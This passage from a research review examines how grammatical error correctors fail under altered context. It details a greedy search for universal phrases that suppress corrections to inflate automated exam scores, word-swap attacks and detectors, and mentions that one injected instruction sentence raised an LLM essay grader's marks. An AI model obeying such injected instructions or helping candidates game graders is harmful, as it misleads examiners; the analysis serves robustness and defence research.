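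Such choices are common. Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, collected many corrections of 52 short sentences from the CoNLL-2014 essays, telling annotators to change only what was necessary. They estimated that a sentence of at most 15 words has 1,351 different corrections on average. Only 1.35 of these, on average, had a probability of 10% or more, and together they accounted for 37% of the corrections people write. The total is a statistical extrapolation, but the rare corrections were not mostly noise, since other annotators judged even the rarest valid 78% of the time.

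More recent work suggests the same for the output of correctors. In *JELV* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), experts judged individual edits from several sources. Standard scoring had marked many of these edits as wrong. The experts found about 620 of 1,960 valid, or roughly a third, excluding 835 pairs that the researchers accepted without a check. The sample may not be representative, and the standard was strict, since an edit had to be grammatical, keep the meaning and make the sentence more fluent.

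*CoCoGEC* contains an example of this switching. LLaMA3-8B changed "a debate over if your loved one is sick" to "debating whether your loved one is sick" when the word "sad" was absent, and to "debating if your loved one is sick" when it was present. Many editors would accept either correction.

Language models also vary their corrections when the input stays the same. In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) had a prompted model correct each sentence eight times with random sampling, and kept only the edits that appeared in enough of the outputs. They assumed that a model makes necessary repairs almost every time, while optional improvements to style vary. Compared with a single output from greedy decoding, keeping the edits that appeared at least seven times raised Qwen3-8B's precision on the BEA-2019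 test set from 54.8 to 73.8 and lowered its recall from 62.9 to 53.7. For every 100 edits in the references, the system made about 33 fewer edits that the references lack and nine fewer that they contain.

Most of the unstable edits were therefore ones no annotator had made, and so were probably unnecessary. This fits with the model switching between acceptable versions, and probably explains much of ChatGPT's low CRS. But the nine lost repairs show that some necessary corrections are also unstable. Random sampling is only a rough guide to what happens when the words of the input change and the decoding doesn't.

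The TEM-8 cases should help decide between the two explanations, since most of their errors have one right answer. All five correctors had their highest CRS there, as the second explanation predicts. But the improvement was modest (for BART, from 43.4% on CoNLL-2014 to 48.6%), and TEM-8 sentences also have the fewest errors, which leaves fewer corrections to vary. Even with definite answers, BART was inconsistent in about half the cases. More than half of its TEM-8 edits did not match the reference, so it could still have been switching between optional edits elsewhere in these long sentences.

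Each explanation is probably right for some of the cases. The printed examples include failures that cannot be explained as a choice between good corrections, such as leaving "bump up" in place. But even those failures do not necessarily mean that the corrector misunderstands grammar. If a corrector edits only when its confidence reaches a certain level, almost any change to the sentence can move a borderline case above or below that level.

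Zhang and colleagues did not sort a sample of the differing outputs by hand into lost repairs, equally good repairs and needless edits elsewhere, which would be necessary to find out how common each kind of inconsistency is. They also did not measure how consistently a human editor would correct the six versions of a sentence, so it is hard to say how far a CRS of 43.5% falls below a careful person's score.

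### Longer passages and newer models

*CoCoGEC* took its altered sentences from RobustGEC and added text around them. In one of the failures that prompted this, GPT-4 corrected "least" to "most" and "facilitate" to "facilitating" in a sentence about discovery learning, but left the same mistakes in a longer passage about active participation.

In the same comparison, word-level changes lowered GECToR's F0.5 by 2.6 points and added sentences lowered it by 18.3. *CoCoGEC* concludes that shifts in the wider context are the main source of brittleness, but most of the larger drop reflects GECToR's ordinary tendency to over-correct. Recall fell from 38.7 to 33.6, a loss of about one repair in eight, and only this loss shows that the added context disturbed GECToR. Precision fell from 62.4 to 38.4, which means that for every 100 edits in the references, GECToR's unmatched edits rose from about 23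 to 54. But the text was now about three times as long, and all the new text was supposed to be free of errors. A corrector that makes needless edits at a constant rate would make three times as many in that much text, and GECToR's increase was smaller than that.

The longer inputs made full consistency rare. On the extended TEM-8 set, CRS was 16.6% for Qwen3-8B, 8.7% for GPT-4o, 6.4% for GECToR, 1.1% for LLaMA3-8B and 0.8% for T5. There were only 265 cases, so T5's score amounts to two cases. These figures aren't comparable with those of 2023, because the models were trained differently and the extra sentences offer many more places for the output to vary. *CoCoGEC* also doesn't make clear whether all six versions of a case received the same extra sentences. If they did not, the score measures the effect of several new sentences rather than one changed word. The results also call for caution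 because some rows for models with additional training exactly repeat other models' figures.

GPT-4o scored slightly higher than Qwen3-8B on P-CRS but only about half as high on CRS. Its inconsistencies were spread over more cases than Qwen3-8B's. A user who revises a sentence once would probably notice little difference between the two models.

*CoCoGEC* also gave Qwen3-8B between one and ten extra sentences on each side of the error, and the model's F0.5 fell as the passage grew. Longer input does not always encourage over-correction, since the prompted commercial models that Karpo and Chernodub tested made fewer edits per sentence in larger batches. However, every sentence in those batches was part of the test, while *CoCoGEC* surrounded one faulty sentence with others.

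RobustGEC covers only formal written English, and no comparable set of hand-made variants seems to exist for another language. *CoCoGEC* includes a small experiment on VisCGEC, a Chinese benchmark, but it measures only precision, recall and F0.5, not whether a corrector stays consistent under small changes of context.

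## Short phrases and word swaps that suppress corrections

RobustGEC's annotators changed the words around an error without trying to make a corrector fail. An attacker can instead search for the unrelated text that makes a corrector miss the most errors. *Grammatical Error Correction Systems for Automated Assessment* (Raina, Lu and Gales, 2022) applies this attack to automated language tests, where a candidate has a reason to want fewer corrections. The attack adds no errors and succeeds if the corrector leaves the candidate's own mistakes uncorrected.

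### Edit counts as a measure of fluency

Test software can run each of a candidate's sentences through a corrector and count the edits:

S(x) = number of edits between x and C(x)

Here x is the sentence and C(x) is the corrector's output. A score of 0 means perfect English. "I likes to drive a bicycle" should score 2, but if the corrector misses "drive", the sentence scores 1 and the candidate looks more fluent. The calculation uses no reference correction, so the software can't distinguish a correct sentence from one whose errors the corrector missed.

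Such counts do partly reflect proficiency. Bannò, Matassoni and Simakova (2021), in *Towards error-based strategies for automatically assessing ESL learners' proficiency*, found a moderate correlation between the errors that an open-source checker detected and the scores that human experts gave. Allkivi (2026), in *Towards interpretable models for language proficiency assessment*, ran a corrector on Estonian exam texts at four levels, from A2 (elementary) to C1 (advanced). The corrector made 0.038 grammar corrections per word at A2, 0.015 at B1, 0.012 at B2 and 0.008 at C1. A classifier that used only the corrections per word and per sentence assigned 72.5% of 120 new texts to the right level, compared with 25% for guessing, but got only 33 of the 60 texts at B1 and B2 right. A classifier that used only the number of syllables and the average word length reached 93%, partly because the exam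 requires longer texts at higher levels.

Edit counts also miss part of what examiners look for. Bannò (2026) notes that error correction often fails to capture how complex a learner's grammar is, so a candidate who writes only short, safe sentences could get a higher score than they deserve. But correctors can provide more than edit counts. In *Back to grammar*, Bannò and Matassoni (2024) used one to extract grammatical features from spoken English, then graded the speech from those features. Their grader did about as well as one built on BERT when both used manual transcripts, and better when both used automatic ones.

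### Searching for the phrase

Candidates cannot test sentences on the corrector during an exam, so Raina and colleagues looked for a universal phrase, a fixed string of words that lowers the average edit count across sentences when added to the end of each one. Someone with access to a similar corrector could find the phrase in advance and sell it to candidates.

The method came from *Universal Adversarial Attacks On Spoken Language Assessment Systems*, an earlier paper by Raina, Gales and Knill on speaking tests. Adding one six-word phrase to the transcripts of candidates' answers raised the average score from 3.49 to 4.33 out of 6. The system being tested graded the transcripts directly and did not count edits.

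For a corrector, the search looks for the phrase δ with the lowest average edit count over J sample sentences:

(1/J) × [S(x₁ + δ) + S(x₂ + δ) + … + S(x_J + δ)]

The plus sign inside the brackets means the phrase follows the sentence. Trying every phrase is impossible, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹⁶ phrases of four words. A greedy search builds the phrase one word at a time, each time adding the word that lowers the average most, so a four-word phrase takes 40,000 trials. The search needs only the corrector's output, which makes this a black-box attack. The search can miss the best phrase, because a word that does little by itself may work well in combination.

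Raina and colleagues ran the search on FCE training sentences with Gramformer, a publicly available sequence-to-sequence corrector built on T5, which they had trained further on learners' writing. They then added the phrases to every sentence in the FCE, CoNLL-2014 and BEA-2019 test sets, joined by a full stop, a comma, a colon or no punctuation.

### How many corrections disappeared

The search minimises the average number of edits, but Raina and colleagues mainly report the share of sentences with no edits at all. A candidate that reduces a sentence's edits from five to one lowers the average without changing that share, which rises only when a sentence has no edits left.

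When the phrase followed a comma, a colon or no punctuation, the number of unedited sentences rose by 20% to 50%. A full stop worked best. A four-word phrase after a full stop raised the number by almost 40% on FCE and more than doubled it on the other two test sets, although the search had used only FCE sentences. With longer phrases, the share of unedited sentences on FCE levelled off at about 56%.

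Precision and recall on FCE show the effect of the four-word phrase more clearly. Raina and colleagues removed the phrase from the output before scoring, so these figures cover only the candidates' own sentences.

| Input to Gramformer | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 51.6 | 43.7 | 49.8 |
| With the phrase | 51.3 | 30.7 | 45.2 |

Under the attack, Gramformer lost three in ten of its correct repairs. Its F0.5 score fell by less than five points because F0.5 favours precision, so reporting only F0.5 would have understated the attack's effect.

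With the phrase added, Gramformer's needless edits fell from about 41 to 29 for every 100 edits in the references. Its correct edits fell in almost the same proportion, so precision stayed roughly unchanged, whereas the bias towards "keep" raised precision for GECToR. The printed examples show the loss of both needless and correct edits. Without a phrase, Gramformer changed "suitable to wear a jean" to "fashionable to wear jeans". With one, it still corrected "a jean" but left "suitable", which was already fine. In another sentence, it added the missing "about" after "inform you" only when the phrase was absent, so the attack left an error uncorrected.

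Tests that add errors cannot isolate this kind of failure, because a planted error may be too hard to repair. Gramformer repaired these errors when the phrase was absent, and the added words have no bearing on them. It also lost a larger share of its repairs than GECToR, which lost one in eight when *CoCoGEC* surrounded its sentences with ordinary text, though the two tests used different correctors and sentences.

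In total, Gramformer made about 29% fewer edits. Allkivi's figures give a rough idea of how that might affect an exam result. Corrections per word were 20% lower at B2 than at B1, and a third lower at C1 than at B2. If the scale for English is similar, the phrase could move an upper-intermediate candidate up by about one level, but its effect would be much too small to close the 60% gap between A2 and B1. A test that divides edits by the number of words would be even easier to manipulate, because the phrase adds words as well as suppressing edits.

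Software that splits an essay into sentences before correcting it would separate the full-stop version of the phrase from the sentence it is meant to protect. The versions with a comma, a colon or no punctuation would stay attached to the sentence, but they were weaker.

Raina and colleagues suggest that the full stop attack works well because Gramformer rarely saw full stops in the middle of an input. They counted 214,000 such full stops and 1.79 million commas in about three million training examples. Colons were even rarer, at 98,000, but the colon attack worked less well. They suggest this is because more than half of the examples with colons introduce a list, a fixed pattern that the model learns easily. Their account is plausible, but they did not test it by training a corrector on more inputs with several sentences.

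### Transfer to GECToR

Raina and colleagues tested whether a phrase found with one model would work on a different architecture. They gave GECToR a nine-word phrase found with Gramformer and compared it with a phrase found with GECToR itself. The table shows the share of sentences GECToR left unedited.

| Test set | No phrase | Phrase found with Gramformer | Phrase found with GECToR |
|---|---|---|---|
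| FCE | 44% | 50% | 55% |
| CoNLL-2014 | 33% | 38% | 41% |
| BEA-2019 | 45% | 50% | 54% |

The borrowed phrase had more than half the effect of the tailored one, so an attacker would not need access to the exam's own corrector. But the effect is modest. GECToR already left a third of the CoNLL-2014 sentences unedited before the attack, although only about a tenth of them are free of errors. The borrowed phrase raised the unedited share by five percentage points.

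Raina and colleagues conclude that all correctors are worryingly susceptible, but they tested only two. GECToR resisted better than Gramformer, which left more than twice as many CoNLL-2014 sentences unedited under attack. GECToR was also the stronger corrector on that test set (an F0.5 of 56.8 against 45.2), so its architecture may not explain its resistance. Both are small models from 2022 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the search on a large language model used as a corrector. Language models that grade essays directly are vulnerable to a cruder attack. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), adding one sentence of instructions to each essay raised an unprotected grader's marks by an average of 6.43 points out of 27.

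### Detecting the phrase

Raina and colleagues tried several ways of automatically flagging attacked sentences. One replaces rare words with common synonyms and checks whether the edit count changes. It had little success, perhaps because it was designed for attacks that swap words. Another uses a small language model to measure how improbable a sentence is. It worked to some extent, but learners' sentences are often improbable even without an attack.

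The best sign of an attack was unusually high confidence, measured as the average positional score of the corrector's output, though Raina and colleagues had expected low confidence. They attribute the result to the corrector's tendency to copy, which gives an obscure input word a very high probability in the output. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and Zheng's finding that correctors are least certain about rare words. A simpler explanation is that copying a sentence unchanged involves fewer uncertain choices than editing it, so any phrase that suppresses edits would tend to raise the average.

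An attacker who knows the detector can restrict the search to words that keep the average below its threshold. Avoiding the confidence detector weakened the attack slightly, leaving about 50% of FCE sentences unedited instead of 56%. Avoiding the language-model detector strengthened the attack on all three test sets. Raina and colleagues infer that more natural phrases are more dangerous. The improvement also suggests that the original greedy search missed better phrases, since ruling out words cannot improve the best phrase available. A more thorough search may therefore find stronger effects than those published.

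These detectors judge one sentence at a time. An examiner's software could check the whole essay and easily spot the same few words at the end of every sentence, without using a language model. Another option is to compare the scores of two graders. In the speaking tests, the phrase that raised the neural grader's average by 0.84 raised that of a grader using hand-designed features by only 0.14, and a large gap between the two was the best sign of an attack. Comparing two correctors would probably work less well, because so much of the phrase's effect transferred to GECToR.

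### Swapping common words

A companion study, *Gender Bias and Universal Substitution Adversarial Attacks on Grammatical Error Correction Systems* (Raina and Gales, 2022), replaced words instead of adding them. The candidate learns a short dictionary of substitutions and applies it everywhere, for example writing "metamorphosis" instead of "life". Raina and Gales took frequent nouns, adjectives and adverbs from the FCE training set and searched for the replacement of the same part of speech that most reduced Gramformer's edits. The final dictionary had 14 entries, including gender swaps (the printed breakdown adds up to 15).

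| Test set | Edits per affected sentence, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEA-2019 | 2.665 | 2.512 | −5.7% |
| CoNLL-2014 | 2.554 | 2.437 | −4.6% |

This is a very small gain. A candidate would save one edit in every six to nine affected sentences, and sentences without any of the target words would not change. On the full FCE test set, replacing seven common nouns lowered the average only from 1.428 to 1.410, while the adverb replacements raised it slightly. The candidate would also hand in an essay full of absurd words and lose marks in any test that also considered meaning or vocabulary.

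It is also unclear whether the swaps hid any errors or only removed them. Replacing "many" with an ordinary adjective can correct the grammar, as when "many homework" becomes "difficult homework". Raina and Gales report only the number of edits, not the recall that would separate hidden errors from removed ones. The phrase attack avoids this problem because it leaves the candidate's words unchanged.

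### Gender

Raina and Gales also tested swaps between male and female words and concluded that Gramformer is "worryingly biased". The table shows how much the average number of edits changed in affected sentences.

| Swap | FCE | BEA-2019 | CoNLL-2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male to female | −7.2% | −2.8% | −0.5% |
| Female to male | +64.3% | +15.3% | +14.8% |

The large increases arise because the dictionary turns every "her" into "his". This works for "her book" but turns "I saw her" into "I saw his", which a corrector should fix with an extra edit. The opposite swap rarely causes this problem, because "his book" and "I saw him" correctly become "her book" and "I saw her". The FCE figures also come from few sentences, so neither the 64.3% increase (about 40 extra edits in 110 sentences) nor the 7.2% decrease (about six fewer edits in 40 sentences) is good evidence of gender bias.

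Lund, Omelianchuk and Samokhin (2023), in *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation*, made the swaps more carefully. They matched the grammatical case of each pronoun, also swapped names and nouns such as "actor", made the same changes in the references, and reviewed the results by hand. In a separate set, they replaced "he" and "she" with singular "they". The table gives the change in F0.5 on sentences from the BEA-2019 development set. EditScorer is a corrector that ranks possible edits.

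| Corrector | Male and female words exchanged (556 sentences) | Singular "they" (195 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| GECToR | −0.27 | −9.54 |
| BART | +0.18 | −6.23 |
| EditScorer | −0.96 | −6.44 |

Swapping male and female words hardly changed the scores. This does not rule out a gender bias, because the same set contained swaps in both directions. If a corrector did better on sentences about women, its gains on sentences changed from male to female would offset its losses on those changed from female to male. Scoring the two directions separately would show whether such a bias exists.

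The result for singular "they" is much clearer. Correctors changed "They are a linguist" to "They are linguists", or replaced "their" with "his". A linguist read the output of a version of GECToR on the 195 sentences and found changes of this kind in 32 of them. In a test that counts edits, a candidate would lose marks for each of these changes despite having made no mistake.

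## Training correctors to withstand altered input

Sentences that a corrector handles badly are useful for training, and Wang and Zheng designed their attack mainly to produce them. Later methods retrain a corrector on its own mistakes, or teach it to ignore changes in the surrounding words, instead of training it on attacks.

### Adversarial training

Wang and Zheng's procedure has six steps, of which the last two are optional:

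1. Train a corrector on the BEA-2019 learner data.
2. Attack it on 1.2 million correct newspaper sentences, pairing each altered sentence with its original.
3. Pre-train the corrector on these pairs.
4. Fine-tune it on the learner data.
5. Attack the resulting corrector on every sentence in the learner data.
6. Add the new pairs to the training data, train for three more passes, and return to step 5.

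The first four steps improved correction of ordinary text, raising F0.5 on CoNLL-2014 from 49.1 to 56.4. Random noise or back-translation on the same newspaper sentences gave scores about three points lower. Placing the same kinds of errors at random positions gave 55.0, so most of the gain did not depend on finding the corrector's weak points. The four steps also raised the correction rate from 18.9% to 26.5% when each sentence had one planted error.

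Steps 5 and 6 improved robustness but reduced ordinary performance. Over three rounds, the correction rate rose to 39.5%, while F0.5 on clean text fell to 52.0. With three planted errors per sentence, the correction rate rose more slowly, from 26.7% to 31.7% after one round and 34.5% after three.

Three rounds of training lowered the score on ordinary text by 4.4 points, more than half of what pre-training had gained, though Wang and Zheng call the loss acceptable. They do not report precision and recall after these rounds, so the cause is uncertain. One likely reason is that the attacked sentences contain more errors than real ones, which would teach the corrector to expect too many. Some of the planted "errors" are also correct English, so the corrector learns to make unjustified changes. Wang and Zheng also do not make clear whether the later rounds included the unaltered learner data.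 If those rounds left it out, some loss on ordinary text would be expected.

The gains varied widely by part of speech (correction rates with one planted error):

| Training | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives | Adverbs | Prepositions | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner data only | 19.8% | 23.8% | 13.8% | 14.9% | 20.8% | 24.5% |
| Steps 1 to 4 | 27.6% | 30.3% | 27.2% | 19.2% | 13.3% | 32.4% |
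| Three further rounds | 41.0% | 29.8% | 47.5% | 26.2% | 29.3% | 34.5% |

Results on adjectives went from the worst to the best, while results on verbs did not improve in the further rounds. The attack's fallback rules may explain the gain on adjectives, because a corrector can easily learn to turn "rarely" back into "rare" or to undo a harmless synonym substitution. The test used the same rules and table of learner errors as the training, so the gain may reflect better correction of adjectives in general or only familiarity with this attack.

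### Cycle self-augmenting

Tang and colleagues wanted a defence that would not need a new set of attacked sentences for every kind of attack. Their method, cycle self-augmenting, starts with a fully trained corrector and its original training data:

1. Run the corrector over the training sentences and compare each output with the reference, word for word.
2. Wherever they differ, make a new training pair with the faulty output as the input and the reference as the target.
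3. Train on these pairs, then on a small set of high-quality corrections.
4. Repeat. After the early cycles, keep only the sentences that the corrector got wrong in both of the last two cycles.

The sentences that remain after the filter in step 4 are called regularization data. Continued training on sentences the corrector cannot learn is meant to stop it from fitting the easy ones too closely. A second version of the method uses the learner's original sentence, instead of the corrector's output, as the input in step 2.

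In the first cycle, the Transformer's outputs produced 506,572 new pairs, about four fifths of the 625,467 pairs it started from, but many of the outputs counted as wrong were acceptable. For "I hope you'll attend my suggestions", the corrector wrote "follow my suggestions" in every cycle, while the reference has "act on my suggestions". In another case, it correctly added the missing article to "it was very exciting game". The reference leaves the article out and changes "lost the game" to "lose the game". Tang and colleagues list this as an example of excessive modification, although the reference is wrong.

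The table shows results on CoNLL-2014. The first column is the change in clean F0.5 from cycle self-augmenting (CSA), and the others are average F0.5 over the four kinds of attack, with a gradient-based baseline in the last column. "Hard examples" means training on the original versions of the sentences the corrector got wrong, without the filter.

| Corrector | Clean, change with CSA | Attacked, before | Attacked, CSA | Attacked, hard examples | Attacked, gradient |
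|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | +2.5 | 34.9 | 38.8 | 39.7 | 35.7 |
| BERT-fuse | +1.8 | 34.1 | 39.0 | 38.9 | 39.7 |
| BART | +1.3 | 35.0 | 40.1 | 37.5 | 37.6 |
| GECToR (BERT) | −0.7 | 37.4 | 38.0 | 36.3 | 37.7 |
| GECToR (RoBERTa) | −0.5 | 39.0 | 39.5 | 39.4 | 39.6 |
| GECToR (XLNet) | −0.5 | 40.1 | 40.1 | 39.6 | 39.8 |

BART and BERT-fuse gained about five points under attack, while the edit-based correctors gained 0 to 0.6. The table omits LM-Critic because its synonym scores, both before and after the training, are nearly identical to its Mapping & Rules scores. LM-Critic had also never been trained on human corrections, so ordinary supervised training could account for much of its improvement.

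The gradient-based baseline trains on the average of two losses, one for the corrector's ordinary embeddings (E) and one for embeddings shifted to raise the loss (E′):

L = ½ × L(E) + ½ × L(E′)

This training did slightly better than cycle self-augmenting for BERT-fuse but much worse for the Transformer and BART. It also lowered the edit-based correctors' clean FCE scores by 5.5 to 9.1 points. The size of the shift matters a great deal, but the paper gives conflicting values for it. The main text gives a value of 1, while the appendix describes a search between 0.05 and 0.2 and then lists final values from 0.01 to 0.5.

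### Where the gains come from

The filter contributes little. For the Transformer and BERT-fuse, plain hard examples worked as well as the full method or better. BART's reported score of 37.5 looks like a misprint, because the precision and recall beside it (37.6 and 45.1) give about 38.9. When Tang and colleagues removed all the regularization data from the last cycle, the score under attack fell by only 0.9 points and the clean score rose by 0.5. GECToR's best results came after one or two cycles, when the filter had barely begun to operate.

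Fine-tuning a pre-trained Transformer on sentence pairs that stayed unlearned through several cycles gave a clean F0.5 of 62.6 to 62.8. Strangely, reversing the pairs, so that the corrected sentence became the input, gave 62.5 to 62.9, and scores under attack were also nearly the same. Tang and colleagues suggest that many of the source sentences were already grammatical and that reversal undoes some of the labelling mistakes. That may be true, but the corrector probably gains little from the corrections in these pairs if reversing them makes no difference.

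The final training on high-quality data may explain part of the improvement. Tang and colleagues tried to rule this out by training the Transformer for equally long on the original and high-quality data combined. Its clean score fell from 61.8 to between 55.2 and 57.1, and its score on Mapping & Rules stayed close to 37, compared with about 42 for their method. This shows that more training alone is not enough. But the control mixed the small high-quality set with the much larger original set, while their method always finished on the high-quality set. A fairer control would also have finished on the high-quality set.

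Much of the Transformer's improvement under attack seems to come from correcting better in general. Its average recall rose by 5.8 points on the attack sets, and its recall on clean text rose by 5.6. On the unaltered BEA-2019 development set, its recall for punctuation errors rose from 25.5% to 56.5%, while GECToR (BERT) started at 55.6% and fell to 51.6% after the extra training. The Transformer had an obvious weakness that more training could repair, and GECToR did not. This may explain the difference between the architectures better than Tang and colleagues' suggestions that edit-based correctors produce less varied mistakes and have a fixed list of tags.

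BART's results are better evidence of added robustness, because its recall rose by 7.2 points under attack but only 1.7 on clean text. However, the clean score before training comes from another paper and may reflect different settings. BART's recovery rate for a single attacked word barely changed (38.2% to 38.5%), so the training mostly helped it make the original corrections despite the attack. The Transformer's recovery rate was 35.4% after artificial pre-training alone, fell to 32.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, and rose to 37.7% after the training against attacks.

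An experiment on Chinese gave a smaller improvement. F0.5 on an attacked test set rose from 31.0 to 33.6, but recall fell from 34.3 to 31.3, so the gain came entirely from precision.

### Should a corrector restore the old word?

BART's largest gain was 8.2 points on the synonym set, where the reference corrections are often wrong. It gained 6.1 points on Mapping & Rules, 4.9 on antonyms and 1.1 on back-translation.

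Precision and recall suggest that, after the training, BART changed some of the swapped words back. For every 100 edits in the references, the scorer found about 135 in BART's output on the synonym set, both before and after the training, but afterwards about ten more were right and about ten fewer were wrong. If BART had only begun making more of the original corrections, the total would have risen. The scorer probably counted every leftover synonym as a wrong edit, so changing some back would have reduced the number of wrong edits. BART could also have made fewer needless edits elsewhere, but on clean text their number stayed at about 20 per 100.

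Whether this is an improvement depends on which words BART restored. Changing "the flavour of the law" back to "the spirit of the law" is a good correction, but changing "obligation" back to "duty" is over-correction. Tang and colleagues did not count how often each occurred. Their training pairs could encourage over-correction, since a pair with "follow my suggestions" as input and "act on my suggestions" as target trains a corrector to replace one good phrase with another. The number of needless edits on clean text stayed steady, which suggests that the damage was limited there, but ordinary test sentences contain few of the unusual words that a synonym attack introduces.

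It makes no sense to train a corrector to change a harmless synonym back to the original word. Copying the synonym into the target sentence teaches the corrector to leave it alone and still repair the writer's error.

### Making predictions agree in different contexts

Zhang and colleagues used context perturbation robust (CPR) training on GECToR. They gave it an original sentence and a hand-made variant together, each with its own correction. Besides the usual penalty for wrong corrections, they added a penalty for treating the unchanged words differently in the two sentences.

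The penalty uses Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(p‖q) = sum over all edits e of p(e) × log(p(e) / q(e))

Here p(e) is the probability of edit e for a word in the original sentence, and q(e) its probability for the same word in the variant. The result changes when p and q trade places, so Zhang and colleagues average both directions and add up the results over the unperturbed positions:

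L_KL = sum over positions of ½ × [D(p‖q) + D(q‖p)]

The full training loss is the ordinary correction loss plus α × L_KL, with α set to 1.

Suppose GECToR gives the verb-form edit for "play" a probability of 0.7 in "I like play basketball" and 0.4 in "He loves play basketball", with the rest going to "keep". The penalty at "play" is then about 0.19. If training raises the second probability to 0.65, the penalty falls to about 0.006. It would also fall if both probabilities dropped to 0.4, leaving the error uncorrected in both sentences. Only the ordinary correction loss discourages this outcome. In the researchers' tests, a larger α made corrections more consistent but worse.

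The table compares the full method with several alternatives. CRS is the share of cases corrected consistently in all six versions, and P-CRS compares each variant with its original.

| Treatment of GECToR | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | CRS | P-CRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 33.4 | 48.4 | 46.6 | 87.5 |
| CPR training | 60.9 | 27.1 | 48.6 | 61.7 | 90.3 |
| Same data, no KL penalty | 57.5 | 29.8 | 48.3 | 50.9 | 87.9 |
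| CPR with automatic variants | 60.7 | 26.4 | 48.2 | 55.9 | 88.8 |
| Bias towards "keep" only | 61.1 | 27.9 | 49.4 | 51.3 | 89.0 |

CPR training raised CRS by 15.1 points, and most of that gain depended on the penalty. Training on the variants without the penalty raised it by only 4.3 points. Using automatic variants, made by randomly replacing, inserting or deleting words outside the errors, raised it by 9.3 points, even though some of these variants must have contained new mistakes.

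After CPR training, GECToR lost almost a fifth of its correct repairs. Zhang and colleagues say its ability to correct errors is intact because F0.5 hardly changes, but a gain in precision offsets the loss in F0.5. Part of the extra consistency comes from making fewer edits. The "keep" bias in the last row of the table produces nearly the same precision and recall without any training, but CPR training has a CRS 10.4 points higher, so it does more than reduce the number of edits.

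By other measures the advantage is small or absent. P-CRS is 1.3 points higher than with the bias, and the gap in F0.5 between the best and worst versions of each case grew from 23.5 to 24.3 points.

Zhang and colleagues report using 3,000 cases for training, 500 for development and 2,500 for testing. These add up to 6,000, but RobustGEC has only 5,000 cases, so either one of the figures is a misprint or some cases appear in more than one set. If test cases were also in the training set, the overlap would inflate the gains.

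### Contexts written by a language model

Human annotators are expensive, so *CoCoGEC*, the most recent defence, uses a language model to write altered training examples. The method blanks out a phrase that does not overlap any error, has the model write an alternative, and copies the change into the target. Because GECToR made many needless edits in longer passages, the method then has the model add error-free text before and after the sentence. It checks the result with ERRANT and discards any variant that needs an edit the original did not need.

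The remaining variants receive a score:

score = log P(t | c) − log P(t)

In this formula, c is the altered text and t is the original corrected sentence. The first probability comes from a grammar corrector and the second from GPT-2, a small language model. Both are averaged over tokens. The method keeps the top-scoring 30% of variants. The first term favours variants from which the corrector can still easily produce the original correction, although *CoCoGEC* describes the selected variants as the most challenging. The second term is the same for every variant of a sentence, so it only affects how many variants each sentence contributes. Selection raised GECToR's F0.5 on the extended TEM-8 set from 41.3 with all the variants to 46.8 with the top 30%.

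The table shows the effect of this training on two of the extended test sets, with scores before and after.

| Corrector | Test set | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECToR-large | BEA-2019 | 26.9 → 51.6 | 24.5 → 11.3 | 26.4 → 30.1 |
| GECToR-large | TEM-8 | 39.5 → 52.9 | 34.3 → 31.8 | 38.4 → 46.8 |
| T5-large | BEA-2019 | 27.3 → 32.9 | 38.2 → 31.5 | 28.9 → 32.6 |
| T5-large | TEM-8 | 23.2 → 33.2 | 38.4 → 35.0 | 25.2 → 33.5 |
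| Qwen3-8B | BEA-2019 | 26.7 → 36.6 | 37.3 → 46.1 | 28.3 → 38.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | TEM-8 | 31.1 → 55.7 | 46.4 → 48.5 | 33.3 → 54.1 |

The results for Qwen3-8B are the best of any defence here because precision and recall both improved. On these sets, the small trained model matched or beat GPT-4o and the much larger Qwen3-235B, which the researchers used without additional training. GECToR's gain on BEA-2019 is much less attractive because it made fewer than half as many correct repairs as before. Its score rose only because F0.5 weights precision more heavily than recall.

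Training reduced GECToR's needless edits on TEM-8 sentences altered only by added context from 54 to about 19 per 100 reference edits, while recall stayed almost unchanged. GECToR had evidently learned to leave the added text alone, but a language model wrote that text in both training and testing. GECToR may have learned to recognise the polished style of such text, which would not help with the surrounding sentences in a learner's essay. A test with correct sentences written by people would settle this.

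### Requirements and transfer to other attacks

The methods need very different materials.

| Method | What it needs | Reported cost | Correctors tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Correct text, learner errors, access to the model's probabilities | About nine hours on four GPUs, plus further rounds | One Transformer |
| Cycle self-augmenting | The original training data and a small high-quality set | One to four cycles, no times given | Seven, both architectures |
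| CPR training | 15,000 hand-made variants, or automatic ones | 20 minutes on eight GPUs | GECToR at first, later T5 and Qwen3-8B |
| Generated contexts | A language model to write 25,000 examples | Not reported | GECToR, T5 and Qwen3-8B |

The nine hours include training the original corrector, whereas the other methods start with one that is already trained. Cycle self-augmenting requires no new text, but the training set must be corrected again in every cycle, which is slow with a sequence-to-sequence corrector. The main expense of CPR training is the annotators' work.

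Evidence that adversarial training transfers to other attacks is weak. Tang and colleagues trained a Transformer on sentences attacked with Mapping & Rules and compared it with one trained by cycle self-augmenting, which uses no sentences from any of the four attacks tested. The two did about equally well on Mapping & Rules, but the adversarially trained one did worse on the other three attacks. Some of the gain from cycle self-augmenting, however, was the general improvement described above.

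*CoCoGEC* tests CPR training harder than the method's inventors did, applying it to three correctors and testing them on passages with added sentences. CPR training raised F0.5 by at most two points in eight of nine comparisons and lowered GECToR's score on CoNLL-2014 by 3.5 points in the other. Because CPR was a competing method, the researchers had little incentive to tune it carefully. TypeDA, a 2025 method that uses a language model to add errors of particular types to the training data, did no better with Qwen3-8B, gaining 0.3 points on BEA-2019 and losing 3.4 on TEM-8.

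Training on varied contexts also seems to do little for planted errors. When two to five words per sentence were attacked, *CoCoGEC*'s method raised the share of sentences that Qwen3-8B fully restored by only 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. The gain was ten points with one attacked word, but the single-word results are hard to reconcile with the others. The small gains are plausible because teaching a corrector to ignore irrelevant words does not teach it new corrections.

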